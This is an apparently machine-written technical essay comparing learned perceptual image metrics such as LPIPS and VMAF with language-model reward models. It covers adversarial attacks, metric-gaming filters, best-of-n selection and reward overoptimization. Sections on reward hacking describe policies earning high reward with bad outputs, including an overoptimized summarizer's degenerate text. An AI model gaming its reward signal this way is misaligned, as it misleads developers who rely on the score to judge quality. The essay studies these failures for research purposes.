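# Adversarial weakness in learned perceptual metrics and what it implies for reward models

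## Scores learned from human comparisons, and what it means to optimize against them

A learned perceptual metric estimates how similar two images look to a person. Engineers use these metrics to compare image-processing software and to train networks that produce images. A reward model estimates how good a person would find an output, usually text, and developers use it to train a language model to produce outputs that people like. Both are trained on human comparisons. People choose which of two candidates is better, or which is closer to an original, and training adjusts a neural network until its scores reproduce most of those choices. Both are *scorers*, models that give an output a number meant to match human judgment.

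When a score stands in for human judgment, a program can search for outputs that score well much faster than people can check them. It can find outputs that score very well but that people find terrible. Researchers documented this problem in image metrics before reward models were widely used. They tried defenses such as combining several scorers (an ensemble) and training a scorer on inputs found by attacking it (adversarial training). How much these findings apply to reward models depends on how similar the two kinds of scorer are and whether people optimize against them in similar ways.

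### LPIPS, a distance fitted to human choices

Before 2018, the usual ways to compare two images were short formulas. The simplest adds up the squared differences between pixel values. It treats every pixel as independent of its neighbors, and it fails on blur, which looks like a large change to a viewer but changes the pixel values only slightly. SSIM, the structural similarity index, is a more elaborate formula. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) proposed comparing the internal activations of a neural network instead, a method they called Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS.

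The computation starts from a network that already classifies photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG. Both images go through it. Each layer $l$ produces a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions, and at each position a list of numbers, one per channel, called activations. LPIPS scales each list to unit length, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies the difference in each channel by a weight, and squares and adds the results. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

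$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,ij}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the normalized list for image $x$ at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, $\hat y^{\,l}_{0,ij}$ is the same for $x_0$, and $w_l$ holds the channel weights. Two identical images have distance zero, so a low LPIPS value corresponds to a high similarity score.

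In the basic version, only the weights are fitted to human judgments, and VGG has 1,472 of them. To collect the judgments, Zhang and colleagues took patches of photographs, 64 pixels on a side, and distorted each one in two ways, with noise, blur, warping, compression or the typical artifacts of image-producing networks. Online workers then chose which distorted patch was closer to the original, spending about three seconds on each judgment. This is a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test. During training, a small auxiliary network $\mathcal G$ takes the two distances $d_0$ and $d_1$ and outputs the probability that a person picks the second patch. The training procedure penalizes wrong probabilities and adjusts the weights. It also resets any negative weight to zero, because a larger difference in a feature should never make two patches count as closer.

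A metric's 2AFC score is its rate of agreement with individual human judgments. Averaged over six test sets, people scored only 73.9% because they often disagree with each other. Pixel distance scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. AlexNet's activations with all weights equal scored 68.9%, and fitting the weights to the human judgments raised that to 69.8%. Most of the gain over pixel distance came from the pretrained classifier and only about a point from the human data, so LPIPS is likely to share the classifier's weaknesses.

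Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the whole network to fit the human choices. On the kinds of distortion used in training, the adjusted VGG network scored 81.4%, close to the best possible score, while people scored 82.6%. On the outputs of real deblurring, colorization and similar software, it scored 64.0% against 69.5% for people. The gap grew from 1.2 to 5.5 percentage points on these unfamiliar inputs, even though nobody had designed them to fool the metric.

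### Reward models use almost the same loss

An early reward model for language shows the parallel with learned perceptual metrics. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a language model to write better summaries of Reddit posts. They showed labelers a post with two summaries, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. For the reward model, they took a language model already trained to summarize, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices.

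The link from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise comparison. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and observed preferences are a noisy reflection of those strengths. Writing the strength of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as $e^{r(x,y)}$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_0)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

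Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. With $h=1$ when the person picks candidate 1 and $h=0$ otherwise, this loss and the LPIPS loss have the same form:

| | LPIPS | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | two distorted patches, against an original | two answers to one prompt |
| Score of candidate $k$ | distance $d_k$, lower is better | reward $r_k$, higher is better |
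| Predicted chance of picking candidate 1 | $\mathcal G(d_0,d_1)$ | $\sigma(r_1-r_0)$ |
| Loss | $-h\log \mathcal G-(1-h)\log(1-\mathcal G)$ | $-h\log\sigma-(1-h)\log(1-\sigma)$ |
| Parts fitted to people | channel weights, in the basic version | the whole network |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as "logistic regression on reward differences". LPIPS replaces the fixed logistic curve $\sigma$ with a small learned one.

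LPIPS has a known optimum, because the original image is at distance zero and no image can score better. A reward model has no such reference point. Its loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and no answer is known in advance to deserve the top score. This matters a lot for optimization, because an engineer who minimizes LPIPS can compare the result with the original image, but a developer who maximizes a reward has no known best answer to compare against.

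The human data is noisy, among both labelers and researchers. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When the larger reward model scored summaries of news articles, a kind of text missing from its training data, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Labelers can also make the same mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards a confident but false answer. It therefore helps to distinguish the *proxy score*, which the scorer outputs, from the *true score*, which careful human judgment would give.

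### Gradient attacks, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

For images, the most direct way to exploit a scorer is to follow its gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that moves the score fastest. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it for image classifiers:

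$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

At each step of PGD, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss $L$, keeps only its sign, moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and then projects the image back into the allowed region $x+\mathcal S$ (the operation $\Pi$). This region, called the perturbation budget, commonly permits any change that moves no pixel by more than some small $\varepsilon$. To attack a perceptual metric, the attacker replaces $L$ with the distance $d$ or its negative. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would do little better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD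 as the standard benchmark attack.

The budget is meant to keep the altered image looking like the original. That makes it a perceptual metric too, and the blur example shows how crude a metric based on pixel values can be. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and called better notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later work.

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, and optimization against reward models mostly works by sampling. In best-of-n, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The model being trained or selected in this way is called the policy. The shift in its outputs is usually measured by the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over the new policy's outputs, where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting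 one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which many papers give as the exact value. This bound is about 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. The actual divergence can be much lower. If a model has just two equally likely answers, it can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes.

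Reinforcement learning can go much further. It changes the policy's own parameters so that high-reward answers become more likely, and developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the start. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

They said the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where a sentiment model supplied the reward, policies trained without a penalty reached a mean score of about +8.0 with nonsense like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

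A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, though. The optimal policy under this objective is $\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose one in a thousand answers from the reference policy is bad and the reward model overrates it. Once its score exceeds that of the other answers by about $7\beta$, it makes up half of the optimal policy's output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traced how true scores rise and then fall under optimization, and found that the penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training early.

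A perturbation budget limits how far one input may move, and a KL penalty discourages a whole distribution from moving far. In both cases the designer hopes that the scorer stays reliable near the inputs on which people checked it. The amount of optimization pressure can differ enormously. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a deliberately overoptimized policy that had moved about 250 nats from its starting point. By the formula above, best-of-n would need more than $10^{108}$ draws to move that far.

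### False high and false low scores

Those samples are a good text example of a *false high score*, a bad output rated good. One post came from a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics. The optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and went on to a plea for help full of swearing. The other summaries in the set follow nearly the same template, whatever the post was about. The project also found *false low scores*, good outputs rated bad. Labelers made small edits that improved summaries. When these edits also shortened the text, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, which suggests that the model undervalued good short summaries. Strictly, though, this kind of comparison cannot show whether the model underrated the short summary or overrated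 the long one. 2AFC has the same limitation because agreement rates combine both kinds of error.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows errors in both directions when automatic judges score images. It compares one image from a generator trained by reinforcement learning with the best of 16 from the untrained version, as picked by a vision-language model. People checked 796 of the images against their prompts and found the best-of-16 images correct 5.5 percentage points less often. An automatic judge built on an object detector reported almost twice that gap because it rejected more of the untrained generator's correct images (false lows). A second judge, itself a vision-language model, reported no gap. It accepted more of the picker's mistakes (false highs), as one would expect if the picker and judge share blind spots.

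In reward hacking, a policy earns high scores with bad outputs. An attack on a perceptual metric can either raise or lower the distance $d$. Lowering $d$ for a visibly damaged copy is closer to reward hacking, because it gives a bad output a good score. In 2019, researchers attacked LPIPS in the other direction, raising $d$ for faithful copies. Such an attack shows that a metric is fragile, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a policy is optimized against a reward.

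The two errors also have very different costs under selection. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for a system that draws $N$ answers, has a verifier accept or reject each, and submits a random accepted one. If $a$ is the chance that a draw is both correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted at all, the system succeeds with probability

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

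Suppose one answer in five is correct on some task. A strict verifier that accepts half of the correct answers and no wrong ones has $a=s=0.1$, and with 32 draws the system succeeds 97% of the time. A lenient verifier that accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten has $a=0.2$ and $s=0.28$, so success can never exceed 71%, even though this verifier judges about 92% of individual answers correctly and the strict one only about 90%. Real systems more often submit the top-scoring answer. Iyengar showed that their success rate tends toward the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, and an average over ordinary outputs barely reflects that share.

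In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), selecting among 32 answers with a perfect verifier solved 77.2% of 512 grade-school mathematics problems. Flipping a random 10% of the verdicts cut that to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%, not far above the 20.9% the model solved without selection. These errors were random, and an optimizer that seeks out a scorer's mistakes should do more damage at the same error rate.

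Some inflation of scores is harmless. If each score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, the winner of a best-of-$n$ contest is overrated on average by $\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\,m_n$, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). Here $V$ is the variance of the error, $\lambda$ is the share of score variance due to real differences in quality, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws (about 1.8 for $n=16$). This is the winner's curse known from auctions. Under those assumptions, the winner's true quality still rises with $n$, but more slowly than its score. For true quality to fall, some bad outputs must score far higher than normal error would allow.

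A high agreement rate does not rule out such outputs. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except for one terrible answer, which it scores highest, and the policy writes that answer once in a thousand tries. The model's accuracy on random pairs of answers is about 99.8%, but best-of-16 picks the terrible answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 picks it 63% of the time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks usually measure accuracy on answers from other sources, while training applies the reward model only to answers from the current policy. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. The paper proves that even with a perfectly accurate reward model, training can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy tends to write.

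The same problem arises when a scorer is checked on ordinary outputs and then used for selection. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) used unselected answers to set acceptance thresholds for verifiers of mathematical reasoning, and the error rate among accepted answers rose as $n$ grew. The effect can be small for image generation. In *Calibrate What You SHIP*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) fitted a threshold to individual images and applied it to the results of a 16-image search. They aimed for an average loss of 0.30 and got 0.310. However, a search over 16 images applies only mild optimization pressure, and a second vision-language model, rather than people, measured the loss.

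In Mądry and colleagues' notation, ordinary testing estimates $\mathbb E[L(\theta,x,y)]$, the average loss over naturally occurring inputs. An attacker cares about $\mathbb E[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)]$, the average of the highest loss within the perturbation budget $\mathcal S$ around each input. The ordinary average can be close to zero while the maximum is large around almost every input, because the worst points may take up so little of the space that random sampling would almost never hit one.

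## 2008 to 2021: Optimized images and inflated video quality scores

If random sampling almost never finds a metric's worst errors, a computer can search for them instead. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) introduced a test based on this idea ten years before LPIPS. Researchers usually compared two metrics by collecting human ratings of a fixed set of distorted images and checking which metric matched the ratings better. One popular set, LIVE, had 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, a tiny sample of the possible images. An image with $N$ pixels is a point in $N$-dimensional space, and placing one sample in each orthant (the $N$-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant) would take $2^N$ images.

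Their competition looks for images on which two metrics disagree. It starts from a photograph with random noise added. A program changes the noisy image to get the best possible score on metric $M_2$ while keeping its score on metric $M_1$ fixed, then starts again and looks for the worst possible $M_2$ score under the same constraint. The two resulting images have equal $M_1$ scores and very different $M_2$ scores. If people can easily tell which one is better, $M_1$ is wrong. The program then swaps the metrics and repeats the search.

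To keep $M_1$ fixed, the program removes from the gradient of $M_2$ the part that would change $M_1$:

$$G=\nabla M_2-\frac{\nabla M_2^{T}\,\nabla M_1}{\nabla M_1^{T}\,\nabla M_1}\,\nabla M_1$$

The method takes a small step along $G$ or against it, then corrects along $\nabla M_1$ to restore the exact value of $M_1$. This is close to projected gradient descent, except that the perturbation can produce any image with the same $M_1$.

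A simple case shows why so few images are enough. Suppose one model measures the contrast of a bright square as its luminance minus the background's, and another divides that difference by the background's luminance. A square of luminance 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 90 have equal contrast under the difference model, but the ratio model gives the darker pair nine times the contrast of the brighter one. At least one model must be wrong about this comparison, and a person can settle which. Many randomly chosen comparisons wouldn't help us choose between the models, because the two would agree on them.

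Wang and Simoncelli compared mean squared pixel error (MSE) with SSIM, which they had both helped to design. They made 200 pairs of images from ten photographs at ten noise levels, and five people, one of them an author, judged each pair twice. At low noise, nobody could tell the images in a pair apart. At medium and high noise, people picked the better of two equal-MSE images much more reliably than the better of two equal-SSIM images, on which they often disagreed with each other. SSIM was the better metric on this test, but it failed too. In one example, two images had the same SSIM although obvious local damage made one look clearly worse.

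A metric can win the competition and still be unreliable. A bad pair that people can see is conclusive evidence of a flaw, but failing to find one proves little because the search can get stuck in a local optimum. The search also misses any error that both metrics share, since it only looks for disagreement. A defense based on disagreement within an ensemble likewise misses errors that all its members share.

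The synthesized images can also look very unnatural. Ma and colleagues avoided this in *Group MAD Competition* (2016) by comparing 16 metrics on pairs chosen from a pool of 94,880 distorted images. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) extended the approach to image classifiers. Choosing from a pool is a milder form of optimization, closer to best-of-n, and it can only find errors on images in the pool.

### Eigen-distortions: similar accuracy, different errors

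The competition needs two metrics, but Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, including Simoncelli, tested one model directly against people in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017). For a given photograph, they computed the small changes that the model predicts people will notice most and least easily, then measured how strong each change had to be before people could see it.

Let $f(x)$ be the model's internal response to image $x$, and let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the pixels. If the response has simple Gaussian noise, the Fisher information matrix $J=A^TA$ describes how visible each small change should be. Its eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the most and least noticeable changes, or *eigen-distortions*. The predicted detection threshold is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. A model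 whose largest eigenvalue is 10,000 times its smallest therefore predicts that the least noticeable distortion must be 100 times as large as the most noticeable one before people detect it. The matrix is too large to store, but repeatedly multiplying an image by it finds these two directions.

Berardino and colleagues fitted several models to the same database of human quality ratings. One was a generic neural network with 436,908 parameters. Another took a weighted sum of squared differences across the layers of VGG16, with 13 weights fitted to the ratings, much as LPIPS did a year later. A third had only 12 parameters and imitated early stages of human vision, including how it adjusts its sensitivity to local brightness and contrast. The three models' predictions correlated with held-out ratings at 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82 respectively, so an ordinary benchmark would have ranked the 12-parameter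 model last.

In the eigen-distortion test, 19 people compared six original photographs with distorted versions of various strengths, and the 12-parameter model was by far the best at predicting which distortions they could see. Even a simplified version of that model, whose correlation with the human ratings was only 0.74, beat both neural networks. The weighted VGG16 model did slightly worse than VGG16's early layers did without any fitting to human ratings. Berardino and colleagues concluded that the small models' built-in structure had kept them from learning rules that worked only on the rated images.

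In this test, a model's score is falsely high if people easily see a change it predicts will be invisible, and falsely low if they barely notice a change it predicts will be obvious. However, the method examines only tiny changes around one photograph, in the two most extreme directions. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that it cannot distinguish two models whose extreme directions are similar, even if they differ greatly elsewhere.

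### Eleven metrics as training targets

Engineers who optimize against a metric usually want a better image. *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they get one, starting with an easy task for 17 metrics. An optimizer began with pure noise or a compressed copy of an original image and changed the pixels to bring the result as close as possible to the original, as measured by the metric. Every metric's score improved substantially. Optimizing MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several scales) and a few others recovered the original, but optimizing many metrics produced an image that looked worse than the starting point. Ding and colleagues attributed these failures to the information that the metrics discard. If many different images produce the same internal representation, the metric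 gives the original and a damaged copy that shares its representation the same score.

They dropped the worst performers and some near-duplicates, which left ten metrics, and added plain average pixel error as an eleventh. They then trained a network against each metric for each of four tasks, which were removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and compressing images. This took about 1,000 hours of GPU time and produced 44 networks. In 43 of the 44, the network trained on a metric scored best on that metric, so the optimization had worked. Then 25 people compared a total of 4,400 pairs of results, each shown next to the original image.

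Average pixel error and MS-SSIM did best at removing noise. LPIPS and DISTS did best on the other three tasks. Like LPIPS, DISTS compares neural network activations, but it also tolerates changes in texture. The same four researchers developed DISTS, which is a reason for some caution, but they did not develop LPIPS, which performed about as well on everything except enlarging images. Many of the other metrics gave worse results than average pixel error, the crudest metric in the set.

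A metric's agreement with human ratings of ordinary distorted images predicted these results poorly. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with human ratings on TID2013, a standard database of 3,000 distorted images, and its 2AFC score on the deblurred images from the experiment. Random guessing would give a 2AFC score of 50%.

| Metric | Correlation on TID2013 | 2AFC score on optimized deblurred images | Typical flaw after optimization |
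|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.889 | 47.0% | ringing (false ripples near edges) |
| FSIM | 0.851 | 49.0% | ringing |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 79.0% | leftover noise mistaken for texture |
| GMSD | 0.823 | 45.4% | ringing |
| MS-SSIM | 0.816 | 56.8% | blur |
| Most Apparent Distortion | 0.740 | 67.1% | white dots |
| LPIPS | 0.670 | 78.8% | leftover noise mistaken for texture |
| VIF | 0.654 | 60.7% | exaggerated contrast |

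VSI had the highest correlation on TID2013 but did worse than chance on the deblurred images, where LPIPS was close to the top despite being near the bottom on TID2013.

The flaws have identifiable causes. VSI, FSIM and GMSD rely heavily on the strength of local edges, so the networks learned to produce ripples with the right edge strength. VIF leaves the contrast of the altered image out of part of its calculation, so it favors images with too much contrast. These false high scores came from ordinary training, with no attacker involved. Ding and colleagues compared them to adversarial examples in which an image gets much worse but the model still rates it highly. They also noted that the particular flaws depend on the network, the starting point and the optimizer.

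The good result for LPIPS is evidence in its favor, but the evidence is limited because each network was first trained on average pixel error and had to learn one procedure that worked across thousands of photographs. An attacker who can change every pixel of a single image has far more freedom than these networks had.

### How VMAF came to reward added contrast

Netflix ran into the same problem with a learned metric that the video industry used every day. Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion, or VMAF, compares a processed video with its source and gives a score from 0 to 100. A regression model trained on viewers' ratings produces the score by combining VIF at four scales, a measure of lost detail called DLM, and a measure of motion. Companies use VMAF to compare codecs, the programs that compress video, so codec developers have a commercial reason to raise the score.

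In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019) showed that common filters applied before compression could raise VMAF scores. The team, from Moscow State University, runs a yearly comparison of video codecs. The researchers tested unsharp masking, which increases contrast at edges, and histogram equalization, which spreads out the brightness values. They used a genetic algorithm to search for settings that raised VMAF while leaving SSIM almost unchanged, which is close to a maximum differentiation competition with SSIM as the fixed metric. On one video, VMAF rose from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. On another, unsharp masking did not help. The experiment covered only four videos and had no panel of viewers, so the only evidence that quality had not improved was SSIM and their own inspection of the frames.

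The cause lies in VMAF's components, as Zhi Li of Netflix explained in a memo, *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (2020). VIF models each patch of the processed frame as the original patch multiplied by a gain $g$, plus some distortion. Simplified to one patch, its score is

$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\log_2\!\big(1+g^2S/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_N^2)\big)}{\log_2\!\big(1+S/\sigma_N^2\big)},$$

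where $S$ is the strength of the original signal, $\sigma_V^2$ is the added distortion and $\sigma_N^2$ is the noise in human vision. A perfect copy has $g=1$ and $\sigma_V^2=0$, so it scores exactly 1. Compression usually lowers $g$. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 gives $g=1.5$ with no added distortion, and the score goes above 1, better than a perfect copy. DLM has a similar exception. Normally it gives no credit for more detail than the original has, but if horizontal and vertical detail grow in the same proportion, it treats the change as an enhancement and counts the extra.

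VMAF is a kind of ensemble that uses training to combine several metrics. Combining them did not help here because VIF and DLM both give higher scores for extra contrast. Ding and colleagues' networks had independently exposed the flaw in VIF a few months before Li's memo.

Li acknowledged that modest sharpening can please viewers. Streaming Learning Center's *VMAF is Hackable* similarly found a commercial tool that adds contrast useful overall, though it sometimes darkened a video and made it look noticeably worse while VMAF rose. But even a pleasing filter is a problem when comparing codecs, because anyone can add it to any codec. Google had added a VMAF-tuning mode to libaom, its encoder for the AV1 format. According to the developers' figures, cited in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022), the encoder reached the same VMAF with 37.91% less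 data with preprocessing but only 4.69% less without it, so most of the saving came from filtering.

### The "no enhancement gain" version and the next exploit

Netflix's fix was a cap. In the "no enhancement gain" version, VMAF NEG, no patch can have $g$ above 1, and DLM gives no credit for detail beyond the original's. Li tested it on the first frame of a standard test video, with the usual upper limit of 100 turned off to show the full effect:

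| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed by libaom, normal mode | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by libaom, VMAF-tuning mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The cap reversed the order of the two libaom versions. On two databases of compressed and rescaled video, correlation with viewers' ratings stayed the same, and scores typically fell by one to three points. The cap therefore kept VMAF's accuracy on ordinary video and stopped the known exploits. But an enhancement that viewers like now lowers the score, so Netflix kept the original VMAF for people who want to measure compression and enhancement together.

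A year later, the Moscow group searched for exploits that the cap would miss. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) assembled 618 videos, tried a wider range of filters and again used a genetic algorithm to choose the settings. The strongest filter against the original VMAF was a form of histogram equalization that works on small regions. It raised the score by a median of 50.2% and by as much as 218.8%. Against NEG, a combination of gamma correction (which brightens or darkens the midtones) and unsharp masking worked best. It raised the score by 5.93% on average and by as much as 23.6%. The gain exceeded 5% in 15 of 22 videos.

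NEG was clearly harder to exploit, but exploiting it was still possible, probably because the cap applies only when $g$ exceeds 1. Compression pushes $g$ below 1, and a filter that adds contrast beforehand can raise it again without reaching the cap. Siniukov and colleagues did measure NEG on compressed video. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* also describes earlier work in which simple filtering failed to change NEG until the researchers used a pipeline with compression.

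This time, viewers judged the videos tuned to raise the original VMAF. In 1,584 comparisons across six videos, 114 people preferred the untouched video to a filtered one 58.3% of the time, even though the filters had raised VMAF by 46% on average. Viewers ranked gamma correction with unsharp masking lowest, the combination that later worked best against NEG. They ranked one filter, a tone-mapping method that compresses the range of brightness, above the untouched video. Part of its VMAF gain may therefore have been deserved, if the score is meant to measure how good a video looks rather than how faithful it is to the source. Viewers did not rate the videos tuned against NEG, so the evidence that those scores were falsely high is weaker.

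Netflix kept the cap in VMAF v1, a new generation of models released in June 2026. The "no enhancement gain" mode is now on by default, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of the announcement. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VMAF v1* that the new version also measures added artifacts, because the old one underrated distracting flaws such as blockiness. This change could penalize sharpening artifacts more heavily, but Siniukov and colleagues' results concern the older models, and their search would need to be repeated on v1.

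Encoder developers still have reasons to optimize for the score. The SVT-AV1 encoder has added a VMAF-tuning mode that sharpens the video without running VMAF, according to StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation*. Once developers know which changes raise a metric's score, they can build those changes into the encoder without running a search.

VMAF remains a good metric on ordinary inputs. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Don't Mislead* describes a test of codecs built on neural networks in which VMAF and NEG agreed with viewers better than the other metrics, with correlations of about 0.9. Three of v1's designers have also worked on tests that go beyond such correlations. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used these tests to check 34 metrics against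 basic measurements of human sight. LPIPS correctly predicted that a busy background hides faint patterns. But the metrics generally failed to reproduce contrast constancy, the tendency of clearly visible patterns with equal contrast to look equally strong whether they are coarse or fine.

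## 2019: Attacks on LPIPS and the defense of averaging over random transformations

LPIPS did well as a training target in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but a year earlier Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen had attacked it directly. Their optimizer used gradients from the network inside LPIPS and could change every pixel of a single image. It found images on which the metric clearly contradicted human perception. As a defense, they proposed E-LPIPS, which averages the LPIPS distance over many random transformations of the two images. E-LPIPS is a self-ensemble, meaning that its members are all the same network but each receives a differently transformed copy of the input. Security researchers had already broken this defense in image classifiers, so the claim that it works for metrics needs careful checking.

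### Missed changes and false alarms

Kettunen and colleagues built separate attacks to find false high and false low scores. The *missed-change attack* looks for false highs. It starts from an original image $x_0$ and moves as far from it as possible in pixel values, while the metric still rates the result as close. A reference image $x_a$, the anchor, fixes how large the metric's distance may become. In simplified notation, the attacker solves

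$$\max_x\ \lVert x-x_0\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x_0)\le d(x_a,x_0).$$

The *false-alarm attack* looks for false lows by swapping the two distances. It keeps the image within a small pixel budget $\varepsilon$, so that it still looks like the original, and pushes the metric's distance as high as it will go:

$$\max_x\ d(x,x_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

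Both attacks follow the logic of Wang and Simoncelli's competition, with plain pixel distance as the other metric. Kettunen and colleagues ran them on 30 images, against the VGG version of LPIPS and against E-LPIPS:

| Attack | What the number measures | LPIPS-VGG | E-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed change | distance moved, as a multiple of the anchor's distance | 16.2 | 3.0 |
| False alarm | metric distance reached, as a multiple of the mean distance between images | 3.12 | 0.63 |

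In one false alarm, LPIPS rated a copy that looked like the original as three times farther from it than two different images are on average. The missed changes matter more for the comparison with reward models, because reward hacking depends on false high scores. Kettunen and colleagues thought this fragility explained minor problems engineers had when they used such metrics as training targets without extra constraints.

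E-LPIPS cut both numbers by a factor of about five, but it is harder to say how much error remains. Part of the 3.0 may be harmless, because pixel distance is a poor measure of visible change, and even a perfect metric would let the missed-change attack alter an image somewhat in ways that people barely notice. The 0.63 is clearly an error, because an almost unchanged copy still scored nearly two-thirds as far from the original as an average different image. That would be enough to reverse many 2AFC comparisons between two light distortions of the same picture.

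### How E-LPIPS works

E-LPIPS draws a random transformation $T$, applies it to both images, and measures the LPIPS distance between the results. The score is the average over all such draws:

$$d_E(x,x_0)=\mathbb E_T\big[d(Tx,Tx_0)\big]$$

Each draw combines a random shift, flips, and changes of color and scale. Both images get the same transformation, so identical images still have distance zero. Random dropout, which switches off some of the network's activations, adds more variety. Kettunen and colleagues also changed the network itself. E-LPIPS replaces VGG's max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood, with average pooling, so that every activation contributes. It also compares activations from all of VGG's convolutional layers, whereas LPIPS compares them at five depths.

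The transformations can vary continuously, so the ensemble is effectively infinite and a program can only estimate the average from a sample. This is less of a problem when E-LPIPS is used as a training target, because an optimizer can draw a new transformation at every step and the random errors largely cancel over many steps.

A simple calculation shows what averaging can and can't remove. Suppose that, across ordinary images, the metric's error under each transformation has variance $s^2$, and the errors under any two transformations have correlation $\rho$. The error of an average over $n$ transformations then has variance

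$$s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right),$$

which approaches $\rho s^2$ as $n$ grows. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the typical error falls to about a third of its original size. Errors that depend on the exact position or scale of a pattern mostly disappear, and errors common to all the transformed copies stay. An attacker, however, looks for images on which the errors agree, so a low correlation on ordinary images doesn't guarantee a low one on the worst images. VMAF had the same problem when two of its components both rewarded extra contrast.

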